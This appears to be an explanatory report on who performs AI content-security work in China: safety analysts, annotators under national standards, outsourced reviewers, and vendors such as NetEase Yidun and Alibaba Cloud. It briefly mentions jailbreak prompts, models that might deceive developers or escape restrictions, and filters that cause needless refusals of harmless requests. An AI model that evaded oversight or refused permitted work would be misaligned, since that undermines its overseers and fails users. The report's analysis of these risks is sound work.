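DeepSeek is unusually small. It had fewer than 200 people in February 2025, when its chatbot was already famous, and around 300 by the middle of 2026. Its public service has filters that remove answers after they appear, and the company helped to draft the national standard, so somebody there works on content security. Neither ASPI's analysis nor Epoch AI's count of 47 DeepSeek vacancies shows how many people do this work, which department they belong to or how much of it they outsource.

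### A safety analyst at ByteDance

ByteDance's *Model Safety Analyst*, an undated job advertisement, describes one role much more fully. The analyst would join the global data team of Seed, the division that develops ByteDance's models. The analyst first researches how universities and other companies test AI safety, then designs tests for ByteDance's own models and chooses the measures. The analyst also examines the results to find out whether a problem came from the original training, later fine-tuning or the way a product uses the model. Engineers use these findings to change the model or the product.

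The analyst's job resembles the diagnostic work the Hangzhou company had to do after its first failure, when it knew something was wrong with the model but not what. The analyst doesn't spend the day approving or deleting messages. Because the role is on the data team, the findings can go straight to the people who choose the training data.

ByteDance accepts applicants with degrees in computer science, engineering, AI policy, journalism, international relations, law or regional studies. It prefers people who have worked in AI safety, risk management or "trust and safety", the usual term at technology companies for protecting users from abuse and harmful material. It asks for project management experience but sets no minimum number of years. A former social network moderator or a policy researcher who has never trained a model could plausibly apply.

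ByteDance warns applicants that they may have to look at hate speech, harassment, self-harm, violence and material involving child safety, and it offers training to help them cope. The list, which ByteDance doesn't present as complete, omits Chinese political content, biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. The duties are general enough to cover frontier risk, since the analyst would look for new ways to test models in unusual situations. But the examples come from ordinary platform moderation, which suggests that most of the work does too.

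ByteDance's advertisement for an analyst for global models also barely mentions compliance with Chinese law. It requires a strong command of English and treats other languages as an advantage, so a person who reads no Chinese could qualify, but could hardly maintain a Chinese keyword library. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Chinese internet users criticise the authorities in slang and coded language, and that foreign workers often lack the cultural knowledge to recognise it. Reviewers for a mainland service have to know why a harmless-looking number or nickname is currently sensitive. The analyst for global models needs other skills, and ByteDance probably recruits the two kinds of staff separately.

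### Lending reviewers, hiring them or buying the service

A company that already runs a large platform has many reviewers who know the content rules. ByteDance reportedly had thousands of censors years before it offered a chatbot. Such a company can send its reviewers a chatbot's doubtful conversations, add the phrases they notice to a shared keyword library, and assign more reviewers during a scandal or a political anniversary.

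Lending content reviewers to model teams has limits because the jobs differ. A reviewer can delete a prohibited post and move on, but a person preparing a model for filing also has to decide what the model should have answered. Reviewers may know what is forbidden without being able to write an answer that is both informative and safe. ByteDance wants analysts who can trace a failure back to its cause, which suggests that even a company with a huge moderation workforce needs new specialists.

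Alibaba is in a similar position to ByteDance. Its Qwen researchers belong to a group that runs large online marketplaces and sells content-security services to other companies, so they may get much of the help they need from colleagues. Neither the accounts of the 2024 tests nor Epoch AI's study shows how Alibaba divides the work between Qwen and the rest of the group, or how many people do it.

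Moonshot has no parent company whose compliance staff it could use. The CAC tested it in 2024, along with ByteDance and Alibaba, and two years later it was advertising for people to procure computing power and data centres, according to Wu and colleagues. They give no figure for its compliance staff. A company in this position has to build a team from nothing, although it can use inexperienced recruits for some of the work. On average, the Chinese companies in the study required only 1.6 years of experience for technical jobs, compared with 5.5 at the American ones. It is unclear whether compliance jobs also require so little, because shifting political limits are hard to learn without having worked under them.

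The initial workload could be manageable even for a start-up like DeepSeek. At the illustrative reading and writing speeds assumed, one person could prepare the keywords and test questions and read the required samples in about 520 hours, or 13 weeks. A start-up would find it harder to acquire experience of the officials' tests and enough staff to monitor a popular service around the clock. If it hires for the busiest week of the year, it has idle reviewers in the other weeks, while a platform company can move its spare reviewers back to reviewing posts.

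Zhipu's business reduces part of this burden. In 2025 it earned 73.7% of its revenue by running models on its customers' own equipment, and its job ads named government bodies and state-owned companies as target clients. The Interim Measures exempt a customer that uses the model only for its own staff, and a customer that offers a chatbot to the public takes on a provider's duties itself. Zhipu's staff may spend more time helping such clients with documents and settings than reading the public's conversations. MiniMax has millions of users on a companion app, so it has more reason to pay for constant monitoring.

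Buying compliance services from a vendor solves uneven demand, since the vendor can spread its reviewers and its knowledge of the tests over many customers. But a developer can't easily outsource fixing its model, because an outside firm would need access to the weights and training data, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. When officials reject a model, a start-up still needs an employee who can interpret the complaint and tell the engineers what to change.

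## Annotators and outsourced reviewers

Engineers can fix a model that has failed its test by training it on new examples, which annotators (标注人员) supply. Most annotation adds abilities, through tasks such as transcribing speech, outlining cars in photographs or writing a helpful answer about visiting Beijing. Safety annotation trains a model to avoid certain answers and give better ones, and in China it mainly covers the 31 risks in the national standard. An annotator's decision affects how the model answers everyone who asks something similar, whereas a content reviewer's usually affects one post.

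### From a question to a training example

An annotator starts with a prompt, such as a question a user might type, and often with answers a model has already produced. In one invented example, the prompt asks which province has the rudest people. One answer names a province and jokes about its inhabitants, while the other explains that no reliable survey ranks provinces by politeness.

The annotator finds the entry on regional discrimination in the developer's written rules and labels the joke a violation. The other answer is acceptable but stiff, so the annotator rewrites it, marks it as the better one and submits both. A reviewer then checks the label and confirms that the rewrite hasn't introduced another problem. If two annotators disagree, perhaps because one found the joke harmless, an arbitrator decides.

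Engineers can use the question and the approved answer for fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), which makes the model more likely to give that answer and to answer similar questions in a similar way. They can also use both answers to train the model to favour the approved one over the joke.

The company can also use the labelled joke, along with thousands of other labelled texts, to train one of its classification models to estimate how likely a new text is to contain regional discrimination.

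A question about Chinese politics would go through the same steps, but the annotator couldn't rely on common sense. To write a model answer about a former leader, an annotator has to know which account the company considers safe and what to leave out. Good written rules therefore matter a great deal. Developers submit these rules with their filing but have little reason to publish them.

### What the standards require of annotators

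In Section 4.3 of the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) requires developers to train annotators in the relevant laws, the annotation rules, the software, and ways to check an answer's quality and safety. Annotators must pass an examination before starting work. Developers must retrain and retest them periodically and be able to suspend them.

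The person who labels an item can't also review it. Reviewers need to check only a sample from each batch of ordinary annotations by hand, but they must approve every piece of safety data. A safety example therefore takes more labour than an ordinary one of the same length.

An assessor checks these duties mostly by reading training and examination records, at least ten sets of task records, and logs showing that a person approved each safety item. The developer must write separate rules for safety annotation. Those rules should cover all 31 risks, but SAMR makes this optional in the assessment, so a developer whose rules left out a risk such as age discrimination could still pass.

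The companion standard, SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (GB/T 45674-2025), took effect on the same day and goes into more detail. It adds arbitrators, who settle disagreements, and supervisors, who spot-check everyone else's work and watch for data leaks. Whoever organises the annotation has to follow it, including an outside company. Bit Wise read the 2024 draft of the main standard as requiring developers to train annotators in-house. The companion standard lets either the client or the organiser provide the training, so a supplier could run both the course and the examination.

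Annotators may work together in an area with controlled access or elsewhere on secure devices and connections. The software must log what they do. When someone corrects a label, the organiser must record who made the original and who changed it, along with both versions and the time of each. This makes it easy to trace mistakes to a particular worker.

If more than 5% of the safety items fail the check, the organiser must discard the whole batch, so 51 bad items in a batch of 1,000 safety items would waste the other 949. The standard doesn't specify who pays for the lost work, which presumably depends on the contract.

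SAMR illustrates safety annotation with two mild questions: how to download pirated software and how to build a perpetual-motion machine. The model answer to the first declines, explains that piracy is illegal in China, and suggests buying the program or using a free legal alternative. This follows a rule that annotators should respond to risky prompts with "positive guidance" (正向引导), so a bare refusal may not be enough. The model answer to the second explains that such a machine is physically impossible.

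For preference training, each question also comes with a bad answer. The bad answer to the piracy question tells the user how much money they will save, warns about viruses and introduces a list of download addresses. Somebody has to write such an answer or get a model to produce it. Neither example is political, but a bad answer on a political subject would be a statement the company wants its model to avoid.

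### From 30% to 3%

The State Administration for Market Regulation's April 2024 draft of the companion standard recommended that safety annotations make up at least 30% of all annotations for fine-tuning. Bit Wise reported the figure and warned that it might change. The final version recommends only 3%, measured as a share of all annotations rather than just those for fine-tuning. It also recommends at least 200 safety examples for each of the 31 risks, or 6,200 in total.

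Neither the 30% nor the 3% was strictly a requirement. Both versions use "should", and although an assessor looks up the proportion under the final version, passing does not depend on it. Passing does require the assessor to find that the safety data cover the main risks on the list. The companion standard is therefore firmer about which risks the data cover than the main standard is about which risks the written rules cover.

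The table below compares the two versions for developers of different sizes, assuming that all the annotations are for fine-tuning, the developer follows every recommendation, and a reviewer needs an illustrative two minutes per safety item.

| Total annotations | Safety items, draft | Safety items, final | Review hours, draft | Review hours, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 6,200 | 100 | 207 |
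| 100,000 | 30,000 | 6,200 | 1,000 | 207 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The change saves large developers most of the work. For a million annotations, reviewing alone would take one person about six months instead of roughly five years. A developer with fewer than about 20,700 annotations would need more safety examples than under the draft, because 200 are recommended for each risk.

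SAMR gives no reason for the change. The draft listed three drafting organisations, none of them a company, while the final version lists about forty, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and the short-video company Kuaishou. Companies had an obvious interest in a lower figure, although the list doesn't show that they asked for it. There is also a practical argument against 30%. A developer that added a million programming or mathematics examples would have needed hundreds of thousands of extra safety examples, many of them near-duplicates. A model trained on so many cautious answers might refuse harmless questions.

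Because the recommended examples follow the same 31 risks as the rest of the assessment, they don't have to cover frontier risk either.

### The market for outsourced reviewers

Companies that need people to apply content rules can draw on an existing labour market. The most detailed account of it is the Open Technology Fund's *A Silent, Silencing Industry* (January 2025), by an anonymous researcher working with an American organisation that supports internet freedom. The researcher collected advertisements from major Chinese job sites for the years 2015 to 2022 and trained a classifier to pick out those that involved censorship, with several rounds of checks by hand. The classifier identified more than 1.7 million, but only about 560,000 with high confidence. The larger total also includes jobs, such as running a shop's web page, in which censorship was a minor duty.

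The study counted more than 3,000 labour suppliers, which made up 4.2% of employers and posted 10.1% of the advertisements. The researcher used GPT-4 and company registration data to trace which platforms the workers would serve. ByteDance, Kuaishou, Bilibili, Tencent and Xiaohongshu relied heavily on outsourced labour, and the most common suppliers were Renrui and HRPackage.

Outsourced reviewers sometimes work for a company's own subsidiary rather than an independent firm. ByteDance once hired reviewers through Renrui but later moved the work to a subsidiary, Jiyunhudong. Kuaishou also appears to use a subsidiary for all of its reviewing.

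The jobs required few qualifications. Some advertisements asked for a college degree, about 2% for a language or dialect other than Mandarin, and about 1% for Communist Party membership. Some of the jobs had ordinary-sounding titles such as "content quality" or even "customer service", but the descriptions were usually explicit about political censorship.

Full-time censorship jobs paid on average over 1,000 yuan less (presumably per month) than similar jobs, while part-time ones paid about the same. The researcher compared each advertisement with the jobs that the recruitment site Liepin recommended beside it. Those recommendations depend on what Liepin's users look at, so the comparison shows what else the same applicants might have considered. It is weaker evidence that employers paid less for equally difficult work.

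Reviewing jobs also moved inland. They were originally concentrated in Beijing and Guangdong, near the central government and the large technology companies. Sichuan, especially Chengdu, its capital, later became the third-largest centre, followed by provinces such as Hubei and Anhui. These places offered low wages, good infrastructure and many students. The Open Technology Fund researcher assumed that employers moved the work to save money, but didn't test this directly.

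All these findings concern people who review posts, videos and companies' own publications. The advertisements end in 2022, before Chinese companies offered chatbots to the public on a large scale, and the study mentions generative AI only as a subject for future research. The study therefore can't show what safety annotators earn or how many work for labour suppliers.

AI annotation appears to follow a similar geographic pattern. Sixth Tone's *Behind China’s AI Boom Are Computer Rooms Full of Rural Workers* describes data labelling as a way to reduce poverty in less-developed regions. Tencent's recruitment brochure *腾讯运营子公司 2026 届实习生招聘简章* (2026) offers internships in labelling text, images, audio and video for large models. The interns sign with the Chengdu branch of a subsidiary whose group also has offices in Wuhan and Hefei, the capitals of Hubei and Anhui. Tencent thus uses a subsidiary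 in cheaper cities to label AI data, as large platforms do to review posts.

But neither source is specifically about safety annotation. Tencent's interns might label three-dimensional models for a video game. Sensitive political examples are also riskier to outsource than pictures of traffic lights, because a leak could embarrass the developer and a mistake could make it lose its filing. The standards allow both in-house and outsourced annotation, so a developer might keep the sensitive work with a small group in its own office and outsource the rest.

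### The instructions on an unsecured server

In 2025 outsiders got an unusual look at instructions for sorting sensitive material through a dataset that Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found on an unsecured server. The dataset held about 133,000 items and took up 300 gigabytes, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system*. *China's AI content dragnet*, by the research group China Media Project (2025), analyses a small part of it.

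Each article in the dataset came with the same instruction, addressed to an AI model as "a meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management". The model had to place the article in one of 38 categories, ranging from sport and culture to politics, and return its answer in a format that other software could read.

Three of the 38 categories had the highest priority: military matters, social developments and current political affairs. The social category covered social problems, disputes over livelihoods, and emergencies. Its articles included one about a doctor imprisoned for fraudulent diagnoses and another with advice for families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge. The only specific example in the instruction's categories was Taiwan's political situation, listed under political affairs.

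The categories show what someone considered sensitive, but they aren't a list of banned subjects. China Media Project also found official announcements and a cheerful report about Indian and Chinese soldiers on their shared border among the articles. The model had to sort articles by subject, regardless of whether they were accurate or critical. Even this was difficult, since stories about officials sentenced for corruption appeared under both social developments and political affairs. Human annotators following written rules would have the same difficulty, which is why the companion standard provides for arbitrators.

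The instruction's stated purpose was to filter information for "public opinion monitoring", an industry that tracks online discussion for local governments, companies and other clients. A chatbot developer needs different guidance because its annotators have to decide what a model should answer. The published analysis does not connect the dataset to a particular chatbot.

The dataset's owner is also unknown. China Media Project linked the server to Baidu but could not confirm whether Baidu had produced the data or whether regulators had prescribed the categories. Global Voices also described the exact origin as unknown. The dataset is good evidence that somebody in China had prepared an AI model for a job that people used to do, but it doesn't show whether the system was in regular use or how many workers it replaced.

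### How much of the work AI has taken over

The Open Technology Fund researcher found no evidence that advances in text and image analysis, new patents or updates to censorship software significantly changed the hiring of reviewers before 2023. This may no longer be true, because modern language models can apply written rules to unfamiliar text, which older software did poorly.

By early 2025, machines did about 60% of data labelling in China, according to a state television report cited by China Media Project. The figure covers labelling of every kind, and automating a task such as outlining cars in images carries much less risk than automating decisions about what a model should say on Taiwan. China Daily (2025) reported in December that models could generate and refine some of their own training data, which reduced the need for people to do routine tasks, and that companies had begun to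 look for high-quality data from specialised fields. If safety annotation follows the same path, developers will need fewer people to work through checklists and more who understand politics or law.

Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, argued that social platforms still need people to judge ambiguous cases, partly because training data is scarce. When users censor themselves or invent euphemisms, a model has fewer clear examples of dissent to learn from, and posts from foreign platforms are only a partial substitute because people there write differently. Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, sees hope for dissidents in these weaknesses and gives no figures for how many censors remain. But the mechanism is plausible, and it applies to chatbots too, since a filter may miss a new nickname for a leader.

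Similarly, a Tencent department that was recruiting annotation interns in 2026 also builds systems to generate synthetic data. The interns' work included checking quality and possibly improving the annotation standards, tasks that remain when a model produces the first version.

The Chinese standards also require a human reviewer to approve every safety item. They define annotation as work that people or software may do, so a model can write the question, the good answer and the bad answer. If writing each of the 6,200 recommended examples takes ten minutes, a developer could save about 1,030 hours by having a model write them. The 207 hours of review would still be required, but a reviewer who sees hundreds of fluent, mostly correct answers a day may start approving them without reading closely, and the log that an assessor inspects would look the same.

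## NetEase Yidun

A developer without enough trained reviewers can buy a ready-made filter to do some of the reviewing. One of the main sellers is NetEase Yidun (网易易盾), the content-security brand of NetEase, a Chinese company best known for video games and email.

### Tools built for games and social media

NetEase needed content filters long before it had chatbot developers as customers, because players in its online games can type almost anything to each other. In slides hosted by the game engine company Unity, a Yidun engineer listed political, violent, pornographic and contraband content, spam and advertising among the problems of an established game.

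By November 2022, days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Yidun was checking text, images, video and audio for NetEase and many outside companies. NetEase Smart Enterprise Tech+'s *How NetEase Optimizes AI for Digital Content Risk Control and Cost Efficiency* summarises a talk about the system that Li Yuke, who led Yidun's AI work on content control, gave at a software conference that month. Yidun therefore entered the chatbot market with working classifiers, labelling teams and paying customers, much as ByteDance did with thousands of content reviewers.

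Yidun's engineers have since argued that generative AI needs two layers of protection. NetEase Smart Enterprise Tech+'s *How to Strengthen AIGC Content Safety with Multimodal Data and Model Upgrades* recommends adjusting the model during training and then adding an independent check by a third party. NetEase sells such checks, so it has an interest in the second recommendation, but there is also a technical case for it. A separately trained classifier is unlikely to make all the same mistakes as the model, and a role-playing prompt that gets a forbidden answer out of a chatbot doesn't change how the classifier labels that answer.

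In July 2024 Yidun released its own large model for content control. According to 钛媒体, a Chinese technology news outlet, Yidun claimed that the model found over 30% more of some difficult pornographic material, recognised more than 97% of illegal advertisements designed to evade detection, and cut the response time for new evasion methods to hours. These are the vendor's own test results, and none of them covers political content, which matters most to the CAC and is presumably harder to advertise.

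### From API call to verdict

A developer connects its chatbot to a content-security service through an API. The chatbot sends the user's message to the service before passing it to the model, then sends the model's reply to the service before or while the user reads it.

Tencent's cloud division sells a competing service, and its technical documentation shows what such a request contains. With each text, a customer can send details of the user's account and device, which help the service spot repeat offenders. A session number links several texts so that the service can judge them together, in case a user splits a prohibited question into three harmless-looking messages. The customer also specifies which policy to apply, since a children's learning app might want stricter rules than a tool for novelists.

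The service returns a label for the type of risk and one of three verdicts. "Pass" means it found no risk, "Block" recommends treating the text as a violation, and "Review" recommends that a person look at it. Huawei Cloud's *Text Moderation (V3)* documents the same three verdicts, so the format appears to be common, and Yidun's text service probably works similarly.

"Review" is hard to apply to a chatbot because users expect a reply within seconds, whereas a social network can hold a doubtful post for ten minutes while a reviewer reads it. The developer has to decide in advance whether to show doubtful replies and check them later, or to treat "Review" as "Block", which saves labour but leads to more refusals.

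Li's talk describes how Yidun's image service worked in 2022. A small, fast neural network first scanned each image as a whole and cleared 70–80% of them as normal, with no further checks. A second network picked out suspicious regions in the rest, such as a small banned flag in the corner of an AI-generated picture of a crowded street. More specialised models then classified each region. The system used more computing power on difficult images by processing them at a higher resolution or through more layers of the network.

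Separate services read any text in the image, compare faces and look for weapons. Each decodes the file, runs its model and turns the result into a form the customer's software can use.

This arrangement saves money because the expensive models process only 200,000–300,000 of every million images. It also makes the first network's mistakes hard to correct. If that network clears the street scene, the models that would have recognised the flag never receive it. Yidun can set the first network to clear fewer images, but it must then pay to run more of them through the later stages.

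Yidun's engineers have also fine-tuned language models to screen content first and direct it to the right detector. They found that this shortened development and lowered costs.

### Teaching a filter to find rare violations

Very little of the content that passes through a moderation service is prohibited, so Yidun's engineers have few examples for training a classifier. DataFunSummit's *Data‑Centric AI Practices for Content Moderation at NetEase Yidun*, a summary of another talk, adds that the prohibited object may occupy only a few pixels, harmless images can look very similar to prohibited ones, and new kinds of violation keep appearing.

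Yidun employs labelling teams and has built its own annotation software, but it tries to limit manual labelling. A model labels the data first, and people then concentrate on examples where the model's confidence is low or that are unlike anything in its training data. For categories with blurred boundaries, the engineers suggested splitting the decision among several levels of models or retrieving similar examples for comparison.

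The engineers also used Stable Diffusion, an open image model, to create stylised pictures of people as training data, because a classifier trained on photographs may miss a known person drawn as a cartoon. They reported that this reduced labelling work by more than 60% and raised both recall (the share of target items that a system finds) and precision (the share of items it flags that are actual targets) from 30% to over 90%.

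In another project, the engineers built a system that recognises a new category from a few examples, with 97% recall and 87.6% precision. Given 1,000 prohibited images, such a system would find 970, miss 30 and raise about 137 false alarms. A social network might accept that and let reviewers sort out the false alarms, but a chatbot without reviewers on hand would unnecessarily refuse about 137 requests.

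Yidun's newest product for reviewers is an agent that handles complaints. 中华网's *网易智企亮相世界互联网大会，企业级Agent与AI安全能力双双升级* (2026), a promotional article on the portal China.com, reports that one customer used it on more than 2.5 million complaints a month. The agent made the first decision and people checked its work. The average time to a decision fell from 35.7 minutes to 12.3, and accuracy was 99.2%.

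An error rate of 0.8% would still mean about 20,000 wrong decisions a month. The shorter waiting time doesn't show how many reviewers the customer needed, because a case can spend most of that time in a queue. The Interim Measures require AI developers to handle users' complaints, so they could use a similar product, although China.com doesn't identify this customer as an AI developer.

### Why NetEase tells developers to exceed the minimums

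NetEase advises developers to prepare at least 5,000 to 10,000 test questions, compared with the 2,000 in the national standard. It also recommends a refusal rate of at least 97% on questions a model should refuse, above the standard's 95%. Bit Wise, who reported the advice in ChinaTalk, attributed it to NetEase's experience that provincial CAC offices often demand higher scores than the standard requires.

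Provincial offices are well placed to do so because they handle applications first. A developer in Guangdong can't apply in a more lenient province without moving the company, and arguing that 95% is legally enough would delay its launch.

NetEase also gains from the advice. At five minutes per question, one person would need about 167 hours to write 2,000 questions, 417 hours to write 5,000, and 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work, to write 10,000. A ready-made bank therefore becomes more attractive as the number of questions grows. A failed application would also leave the vendor with an unhappy customer, so it has reason to recommend extra questions even where officials would accept fewer. NetEase helped to draft the standard, which makes its advice better informed but also makes its commercial interest more of a concern.

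The 97% target makes sense even if officials apply the standard as written. A model that refused exactly 95% of such questions in the long run would fail the 300-question test by chance about four times in ten, while one that refused 97% would fail about one time in fifty.

The case for 10,000 questions is weaker. More questions help if they cover new subjects or new ways of asking about old ones, but a developer can reach 10,000 by rewording the same 2,000. Once engineers train their models on a bank that a vendor sells to many customers, a high score shows mainly that the models have learned that bank, and officials may ask different questions.

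### Specialists, cloud companies and network-security firms

iResearch, a Chinese market-research company, gave Yidun about 43.7% of the market for content control in large models in June 2026. It forecast growth of more than 30% a year, fast enough for the market to double in under three years. Estimates of this kind depend heavily on what counts as the market. If it includes only services sold to other companies, it leaves out the filters that ByteDance or Tencent builds for its own chatbot. Yidun could then lead the market while checking a small fraction of the conversations that people in China have with AI. A specialist's share also shrinks if the market includes the general security products that network-security firms sell.

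Yidun's closest rivals are other specialists. ITBear's buyer's guide *AI时代内容安全如何保障？* (2026) compares Yidun with two of them, Shumei and Knownsec. Shumei combines content checks with data on accounts and devices, while Knownsec connects content checks to a customer's other security systems. The other three products in the guide come from the cloud providers Baidu, Huawei and Microsoft. The guide puts Yidun first and reads like advertising, so it is more useful as a list of competitors than as a ranking.

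Cloud companies have an advantage over specialists because many developers already rent computing power from them. Adding a filter from the same supplier may only require changing a few settings and accepting an extra charge on the existing bill. ByteDance's cloud division, Volcengine, sells a "firewall" for AI applications that checks inputs and outputs and can replace a risky answer with a safe one it generates. Customers can add their own keywords, banned topics and prepared replies. They can also use it to block attempts to waste their computing power, which is a separate problem from prohibited content.

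Other vendors entered the market from network security, where anquan usually means protection from attackers. Qi An Xin, Topsec, Venustech, Sangfor and DBAPPSecurity all sell products that detect malicious inputs to a model, according to 中华网's *大模型数据防护产品有哪些？* (2026), another promotional article. The article is mainly about a product that prevents employees from pasting company secrets into chatbots. These firms overlap with Yidun most clearly over jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules. Network-security firms treat a jailbreak as an attack on the customer's system, while content-security vendors worry about the prohibited answer it may produce.

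The Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, also sells content checks to companies and other organisations that want to check material before posting it online. Cai and Zhuang, in *Why Chinese entities are turning to People's Daily censorship AI*, describe customers who want to avoid mistakes such as publishing a map that contradicts Beijing's claims in the South China Sea or a photograph that happens to include a disgraced official. No private competitor can match the newspaper's political authority, and it is arguably the best judge of political limits that are often vague and keep changing. A chatbot developer needs much the same knowledge to write acceptable answers about Chinese politics, but it also needs a service that can check millions of replies quickly.

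Volcengine sells subscriptions to its firewall, while other cloud services charge for each check. Some customers pay to install a vendor's software on their own machines, which keeps users' conversations inside the company. Vendors charge extra for human review.

Alibaba Cloud charges US$0.60 per 1,000 calls for one of its international text-checking services, which uses a large language model. The table shows the estimated cost at that price for a chatbot that makes one call per user message and one per reply, based on a 30-day month and no discount.

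| Exchanges per day | Calls per day | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20,000 | US$360 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | US$36,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 20,000,000 | US$360,000 |

A small start-up would pay far less for the service than for an employee to maintain its own filter. A company with ten million exchanges a day has good reason to build its own, or at least to clear most messages with a cheap in-house model. Checking long replies in several pieces as they appear would multiply the number of calls to the service and strengthen the case for an in-house filter.

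### What developers buy and what they keep

Filtering is the easiest part to outsource, since the vendor sees only messages and replies and doesn't need the model's weights. Keyword libraries and question banks are also easy to sell because many developers need nearly the same ones.

A developer that buys a filter still has work to do. If a service returned "Review" for one in every thousand of the two million daily calls in the table, someone would have to read 2,000 items a day. At a minute each, that would take about 33 hours, or about four people working eight-hour shifts. The developer could also buy human review, but it would remain responsible for the result under the Interim Measures.

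Some customers need more help than an API can provide. In NetEase Smart Enterprise Tech+'s *Boosting AI Efficiency in Digital Content Risk Control*, Li described cross-department teams that work closely with customers in a particular industry. The teams collect data from that industry and build specialized tools, for example to protect children or detect fraud. He presented this continuing work as one of Yidun's main advantages, since many suppliers can perform well in a short trial.

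The developer's own engineers still have to retrain a model that fails the CAC's tests, although a vendor can supply the questions that reveal a weakness and perhaps suggest better answers.

Developers have also been reluctant to outsource the formal tests. The standard allows them to appoint an outside agency, but industry insiders told Bit Wise in 2024 that essentially nobody had done so. An outside report would have helped little, since the CAC tests models itself and a developer whose model fails needs to study the failures anyway.

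Outside help has become more visible since then, but the agencies Woo described in late 2025 and consultancies such as Sabio mainly help developers prepare. Their existence doesn't show that many developers now let another company carry out the formal assessment.

Testing software lets a developer keep testing in-house while its staff spend less time questioning the model and more time deciding what to do about the answers. NSFOCUS, a network-security firm, sells a tool called AI-Scan that supports more than 140 commercial and open-source models. The user enters the model's name and access details and chooses one of four content-compliance templates, and AI-Scan then checks the model for risks. The tool can also test the model's resistance to attacks and look for weaknesses in the software the model depends on.

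### Weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous agents

Yidun's weapon detector looks for objects in pictures. It might flag a rifle in a game or a social media post, but that is very different from recognising instructions for making a nerve agent. Yidun's text filters may catch some of those instructions as contraband or terrorism, which Chinese moderation has long covered.

Even a perfect filter of this kind would cover only part of the frontier risk from weapons, because it only decides whether a particular answer may appear. A frontier risk assessment also needs to estimate how much a model could help a novice build a weapon over weeks of questions, many of them harmless on their own. That requires experts in biology or chemistry and long experiments, and Yidun advertises neither.

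The same gap exists for cyberattacks. Chinese security vendors mostly advertise protection for the model and the company that runs it. A firewall that stops an attacker from manipulating a customer-service chatbot doesn't measure whether the underlying model can find vulnerabilities in a power company's software.

Yidun has moved closer to frontier risk with its products for agents. It introduced them at the World Internet Conference on 3 November 2026, in a range that also covers content, data and identity, according to a brief by the news outlet 界面 (Jiemian), *网易智企首发易盾双向架构AI原生安全产品体系* (2026). NetEase's publicity describes the change as a move from what AI "said" to what it "did" (中华网, *从企业上下文到AI智能硬件，网易多项创新成果亮相2026乌镇峰会*, 2026). The products are meant to control which data an agent can reach, which tools it can use and how it carries out a task, and to keep a record for later review.

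Such limits and records could help contain an agent that pursued a goal its owner had not approved. NetEase is selling them to businesses for more ordinary problems, such as an agent with too many permissions or access to the wrong customer's data. Its launch publicity mentions no tests for models that deceive their developers, copy themselves or try to escape human control. A developer could use Yidun's product to restrict an agent and record its actions, but would need other specialists to find out whether the model could get around the restrictions.

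## Alibaba Cloud

Alibaba Cloud already sells computing power and models to many AI developers, while NetEase Yidun has to persuade them to send their traffic to an outside company. Alibaba Cloud's Model Studio (百炼) platform gives other companies access to Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba Cloud also sells safety checks that developers can attach to any model, including Qwen's competitors.

Alibaba Cloud's product description, *Content Moderation*, credits Alibaba Group's experience in governing content. The group had product listings and reviews to check on its online marketplaces long before Qwen existed.

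### Content Moderation and Guardrails

Alibaba Cloud's two main content-security products are Content Moderation, which is for material that people upload, such as social media posts, and Guardrails, which is for conversations with an AI model. The company's *AI Guardrails product overview* recommends Guardrails for an app in which users chat with an AI companion, and Content Moderation for a social network whose users post AI-generated pictures. The products overlap somewhat, since Content Moderation also includes a text service designed for AI-generated content.

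Guardrails has three main checks. The first screens for pornography, violence, political content, abuse and bias, the second for leaks of personal or company data, and the third for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Activation and billing overview*, only the first is on by default, and customers pay separately for the other two. A developer that keeps the default settings therefore gets political filtering but no dedicated jailbreak check.

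Customers can add their own keywords and a library of prepared answers to replace blocked ones, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Features*. The customer's staff still have to write those answers and decide which questions they suit.

An engineer also has to make sure the checks are running. Apache APISIX's *ai-aliyun-content-moderation* documents a plug-in that connects Alibaba's moderation to APISIX, a program that routes traffic between applications and models. If the customer enters the wrong access key, the check fails and the user's message may still reach the model, and the failure might appear only in an error log.

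### What the labels cover

The text service for AI-generated content uses a large language model to assign risk labels, each with a confidence score from 0 to 100. Alibaba Cloud's *Text Moderation with LLMs* lists more than 60 labels for mainland China, 23 of which concern politics. Weapons and ammunition share a single label, but there are separate labels for the current top leader, past top leaders, other senior Chinese leaders and foreign leaders. Two more cover leaders' relatives, one for those who are publicly known and one for those who are not. Other labels cover separatism, ideological violations and disputes in which people defend their rights.

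Some of the service's many political labels only identify a subject, and the customer decides what to do about it, so not every political text is blocked. The detailed labels help a customer treat a neutral mention of a leader differently from what Alibaba calls an inappropriate depiction.

The service also gives each text an overall risk level. Alibaba Cloud advises customers to act immediately on high-risk text and have a person review medium-risk text. They can ignore low-risk text unless they want to catch as many violations as possible.

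The image labels on Model Studio are more specific. Alibaba Cloud can detect disgraced officials, maps of China, crowds, candles and written nicknames for political leaders. One label is for "a specific cartoon character", presumably Winnie-the-Pooh, whom internet users have compared to Xi Jinping. Many of these things are harmless in most pictures, so a bakery that uses AI to design birthday cakes, for example, would want to turn off the candle label.

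For customers abroad, Alibaba replaces the detailed political labels with a few broad ones, including one for content that is politically sensitive in relation to mainland China. Alibaba Cloud's *LLM-based text moderation service* (2025) states that customers can disable any of the service's labels, so a company in Singapore could use this one to avoid offending Beijing or switch it off.

### A blocked request on Model Studio

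Customers have less freedom on Model Studio itself. They can add a setting to a request that turns on paid checks of both the question and the answer, which Alibaba Cloud's instructions illustrate with a program that asks Qwen-Plus for a plan to rob a bank. But Model Studio chooses the checks according to the model. Models in the more powerful Qwen-Max series get a "pro" version, which sometimes uses an additional moderation model, while Qwen-Plus gets the standard one.

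The program receives an error instead of a plan, with a message that the output may contain inappropriate content. The message refers to the output, so the question apparently passed the first check and the second one stopped the answer. The error doesn't include a risk label, so staff who want to investigate have to look up the result in Alibaba's online console. The customer also has to decide what its own user sees.

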